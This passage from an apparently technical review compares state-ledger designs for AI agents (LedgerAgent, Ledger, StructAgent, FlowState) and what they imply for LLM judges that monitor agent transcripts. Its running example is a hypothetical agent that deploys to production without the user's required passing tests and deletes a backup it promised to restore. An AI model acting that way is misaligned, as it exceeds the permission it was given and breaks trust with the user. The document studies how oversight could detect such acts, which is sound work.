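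A builder can also use two calls, one to assess the chunk in free text and one to turn the assessment into fields. For the open models in Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Extended thinking in a single call improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the tokens used and can introduce copying errors, which Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B.

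Using two calls also creates a problem that doesn't arise in maths, where only the answer has to be transferred. If the second call reads only the first call's prose, it can't fill in a status that the prose left out, and by the time the status column shows the gap, the judge no longer has the chunk. The builder could include the chunk in the second call, which uses more tokens, or list the questions in plain language in the first prompt ("For each permission, say whether the agent has used it"). Such a list can lower scores, though, since Haiku scored eight points lower with the detailed prose prompt than with the short one.

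With either arrangement, the verdict field still needs to accept "unclear", as Kwon's tests of mandatory fields suggest.

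## Benchmarks of agents that act from explicit state records

Agents can also work from a ledger, and several recent benchmarks measure how much it helps them. The results apply to judges only indirectly, because an agent that doubts an entry can query the environment again. The agent in the staging example could check the directory for another copy before deleting config.yml.bak. A judge reading the finished transcript usually has only the results that the agent requested. The benchmarks also count completed tasks rather than correct verdicts.

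### Copied records and a policy gate

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives customer-service agents a ledger that a program writes. When a call that reads data succeeds, the program copies the result to a fixed place, so the record of order 1234 always goes to orders.1234. Failed calls don't change the ledger, and neither do replies to calls that change a record, such as a refund. The agent must read the record again after each change before the ledger shows the new state.

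The program shows the agent the whole ledger before every model call, alongside the full conversation. A policy gate then checks any call that would change data. If a is the proposed action, L the ledger and Π a set of rules written as code, then

gate(a, L, Π) = allow, revise or block.

"Revise" drops the call and tells the agent which rule it broke, while "block" refuses the action.

In one run, a customer wanted a $989.70 refund to a credit card, and the agent agreed. Policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile. The gate compared the chosen card with the payment history in the ledger, found that the customer had paid with a gift card, and returned "revise". The gate reads only recorded fields, so the customer's confirmation did not affect the result.

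The table shows average success rates over four trials per task, without and with LedgerAgent.

| Domain | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 69.0% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.5% → 63.0% |
| Retail (114) | 57.5% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 33.6% → 58.1% |
| Telecom (114) | 90.8% → 76.5% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 81.8% → 74.8% |
| Telehealth (20) | 15.0% → 25.0% | 20.0% → 27.5% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

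Uddin and colleagues report average gains of 3.4, 4.7 and 7.3 points for the three models, but those averages give telehealth's 20 tasks as much weight as telecom's 114. If every task counts equally, the gains are about 1, 3 and 8 points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 gained more, 12.2 and 15.5 points, but the team tested them only on airline and retail tasks.

Success in telecom fell for all three models. In that domain the simulated customer can also change the shared data, so an entry can go out of date without any action by the agent. This might explain the drop, but the paper doesn't test it. The share of telecom tasks that succeeded in all four trials fell for Kimi and rose for the other two models.

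The paper attributes the improvement to the ledger and the gate together, citing ablations, but reports no test that removes only one of them. The telehealth domain comes closest to such a test because the gate has no rules there. Displaying the ledger raised success there by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, or six to eight more successes in roughly 80 trials per model. This is weak evidence that the display helps. The agents could also still consult the whole conversation, whereas a chunk judge would have only the ledger for earlier chunks.

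### The gate as a small judge

The gate makes a small judgment from recorded state, since it takes an action and a ledger and rules on whether the action is permitted. Two similar rules would cover the staging example:

- A production deployment at step s needs an unused permission and a passing test run between step 44 and step s.
- The agent must not delete the only copy of a file that it has promised to restore.

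The deployment at step 71 breaks the first rule, and the deletion at step 76 breaks the second. Given the right entries, a program could detect both violations without calling a model.

LedgerAgent itself would have reached neither the permission nor the promise, because both appear only in messages. Its 28 rules also come from a policy its developers knew in advance, while the user in the example sets a condition halfway through the conversation. In customer service, the facts that decide whether an action is allowed, such as the booking date or the payment method, are often in a database.

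A judge would also need different outcomes. LedgerAgent's gate returns "revise" both for a definite violation, as with the refund, and when a rule requires evidence that the ledger lacks. An agent can respond to both by trying again, but a judge would need to label the first a violation and the second "unclear". Where a rule doesn't demand explicit evidence, the gate treats a missing record as no violation. A judge that did the same would clear actions whenever the ledger's writer had lost the relevant entry.

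The requirement to read again after every change also needs adapting, because a judge can't request another read. After the agent moves config.yml at step 8, LedgerAgent's ledger would show the file in its old place until the agent listed the directory. A judge could instead record "moved to config.yml.bak by a successful command at step 8; no listing since", which preserves the evidence without overstating it.

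A gate that checks proposed actions also can't detect a missing action. The agent had missed a required action in 70.3% of the failed LedgerAgent runs that Uddin and colleagues analysed. Broken promises are often omissions too. If the agent had left the backup alone and finished, no proposed action would have triggered a check, so a judge should also review all open commitments at the end of the transcript.

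### A ledger that tracks what is out of date

The coding runtime called Ledger, from *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, records which parts of files the agent has received, what it has modified and which commands it has tried. Its most useful idea for a judge may be its test of whether an observation is still current. Each tracked file f has a counter n_f that rises when the agent edits the file, and a global counter N rises after any tracked change. An observation from step t counts as current at step s if

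n_f(s) = n_f(t) and N(s) = N(t).

In a variant of the staging example, the tests pass at step 52, the agent edits the code at step 60, and it deploys at step 71. The entry "tests passed" is true, but the global counter has risen since the test run. The judge could check whether the user's condition applied to the version the agent deployed.

The runtime's definition of a relevant change would need revising, though. It leaves out scratch files and backups, which it identifies by name and extension. This keeps clutter away from an agent that is fixing a bug, but it would probably exclude config.yml.bak, the file that matters most in the example.

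Ledger uses its record to display a short summary of the current state before the agent acts and to check each command before it runs. If a command would only repeat an earlier search or file read, Ledger can point the agent to the previous result. It allows repeated test runs, but gives a warning if nothing has changed.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the full system raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.2% and MiniMax M2.5's from 75.8% to 81.0%, gains of 8.0 and 5.2 points. Total costs fell by 28.9% and 31.8%. With OpenAI's Codex agent, success rose by 3.4 points and cost fell by 24.4%. The ablation tested the display and the checks separately:

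| Version | Solved, GPT-5 mini | Model calls | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Ledger | 281 | 10,100 | 379 | 30,200 |
| Display only | 320 | 8,900 | 385 | 21,300 |
| Checks only | 321 | 10,800 | 402 | 29,200 |
| Both | 321 | 8,900 | 405 | 20,600 |

The paper concludes that the checks produced most of the gain in accuracy and that the display mainly saved work. This fits the MiniMax results, where the checks alone added 23 solved tasks, while the display alone added 6 and cut calls by nearly 30%. With GPT-5 mini, however, either part alone achieved almost the entire gain. Each configuration ran only once, and the paper notes that success can vary by a few points between runs, so the 17-task gap between the two parts for MiniMax is also uncertain.

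These checks test for wasted repetition but not for whether an action is authorised, so the ablation provides little evidence about whether checking permissions against a ledger would make a judge more accurate.

The benchmark has known faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models didn't solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and many of these tests reject correct solutions. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, which suggests they were trained on those tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

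Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good work either. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed patches that the automatic grader had accepted, and would have declined to merge many of them (METR, 2026).

These faults affect an agent with and without Ledger alike, so they probably distort the absolute scores more than the gains. But they leave less room to measure improvement among the highest-scoring agents. If none of the 82 faulty problems could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to MiniMax's 81.0%.

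### Evidence before a status change

*StructAgent*, which operates desktop applications, has a stricter rule for changing its record. Each requirement has the status "pending", "verified" or "invalidated". If σ is the old status and d the verifier's decision, the new status is

- verified, if d confirms the requirement;
- invalidated, if d finds evidence against it;
- σ, otherwise.

The agent's claim to have finished a step does not change the step's status. The verifier is a language model that judges from the screen and can also request one read-only check, such as searching a file or reading spreadsheet cells. A clear result from that check overrides its judgment from the screen. In one task, the agent appeared to have exported an image, but the verifier found no matching file and kept the step pending until a command showed that the image was on disk.

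On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, StructAgent raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 27.0% to 46.9% and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%. The status rule can't explain all of the improvement, since Agent S3, which has no verifier-controlled statuses, reached 60.2% with the same 27B model. No published experiment removes the rule while keeping the rest of StructAgent.

The closest thing to an ablation is a direct test of judging that compares two versions of the verifier. Both versions judged whether 354 runs had completed their tasks, with the benchmark's own checker as the standard. The version given only screenshots identified 67% of the successful runs, and the version that could also use structured checks identified 81%. The F1 score, which combines this measure with precision, rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

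Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, hardly changed. The published figures imply a precision of about 0.72 for the structured version, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed.

Reviewers also examined 100 disagreements between the two verifiers at intermediate steps. They agreed with the structured verifier in 63 cases and the screenshot verifier in 31, and found 6 unclear. Some structured checks had matched outdated evidence or evidence that only resembled what the task required.

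A chunk judge would probably gain less from structured checks than StructAgent does, because StructAgent can run them on the live computer, while the judge can search only the outputs already in the transcript. Those outputs may still include command results that a screenshot wouldn't show.

An audit of 83 failed runs attributed 30% of them to the verifier. Sometimes it failed to detect that a later action had undone earlier progress. An entry saying that config.yml is safely in backup would become false in the same way at step 76. A judge therefore has to look for evidence against old entries as well as evidence for new ones.

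StructAgent also has a final auditor, which rereads the user's task and allows that the list of requirements may be wrong, because a model wrote it at the start. In a spreadsheet task, the auditor rejected a claim that the work was complete when only 8 of 21 cities were in place. A judge could similarly keep the user's messages for its final call and compare them with the ledger. Those messages would have to include ones from the middle of the transcript, since the deployment condition arrives only at step 44.

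### Separating observations from judgements

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's entries by where they come from. Preferences record what the user wants and any constraints. Knowledge records tool observations, and attributes record facts about particular things that the model draws from those observations. Judgements are the agent's own assessments and plans, and artifacts are outputs such as code. Entries can link to one another, and the program keeps any raw tool result that an entry cites.

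In the paper's example, an agent books hotel A for $200. Hotel B's price later drops to $160, but cancelling A would cost $80, so switching would cost $240 in total. The decision to book A links to the cancellation terms, and the terms link to the original policy text, so the agent can reopen the evidence before deciding again.

In the same way, a judge could link an early verdict such as "configuration handled safely" to the steps behind it. A later call could then reopen those steps if the transcript was still available. As in the live trace model, revising an entry from an earlier request means adding a new entry and keeping the old one in the record.

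But the labels are only as reliable as the model that assigns them. FlowState's program checks that identifiers and links are valid, not that an entry's content matches its type, so a false claim by the agent could still enter the record as an observation. A judge would also need separate types for the agent's promises and the judge's own verdicts. FlowState would probably file promises with plans, under judgements.

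The main ablation doesn't test this separation. It replaces one of two other mechanisms at a time and measures the average share of subtasks that the agent completed:

| Version | Travel planning | Shopping | Tokens for shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FlowState | 12.6% | 42.9% | 45 million |
| Entries built only from final responses | 9.2% | 32.1% | 69 million |
| All old entries always in view | 9.4% | 44.7% | 115 million |

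Updating entries during the work did better than building them by fixed rules at the end of each request. Opening old entries on demand helped in travel planning and saved tokens in both domains, but led to slightly fewer completed shopping subtasks than keeping everything in view. Agents rarely completed whole tasks. Full FlowState completed 8 of 150 shopping tasks and 2 of 270 travel tasks. Li and colleagues say they did not isolate the effects of individual design choices, so the case for separating observations from judgements rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

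### From agent success to judging accuracy

On a separate set of retail tasks, FlowState raised the share of successful runs from 73.7% to 81.6%, while the share of reference actions that the agent matched fell from 90.4% to 85.5%. The lower match rate doesn't prove that the agent made more mistakes, because different actions can lead to the same correct result. But the two measures can move in opposite directions, and a judge that looks for unauthorised actions has to be right about the steps.

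Task success can also hide a gate's false alarms. In LedgerAgent's test, 26 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to change data. In the other 24, a gate that blocked every change would prevent all unauthorised changes, even if it couldn't tell them from legitimate ones. Uddin and colleagues don't report how often their gate missed violations or blocked permitted actions.

An agent can succeed despite a weak internal verifier. StructAgent nearly doubled Qwen3.5-27B's success rate even though its verifier accepted many failed runs. If the verifier wrongly rejects a finished step, the agent may only do extra work, whereas a transcript judge that makes the same mistake reports a fault that didn't occur.

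Two practices from these systems should still transfer to a judge, because neither requires the ability to act. A program can write the entries for files and variables, and the judge can require evidence before it changes a status. For example, a promise to restore config.yml would stay open until the transcript showed that the file had been restored.

Neither practice can create entries for most permissions and promises, because these don't appear in tool returns. If a model extracts the deployment permission from the user's message but omits "if the tests pass", the gate will allow the deployment and cite step 44 as the authorization.
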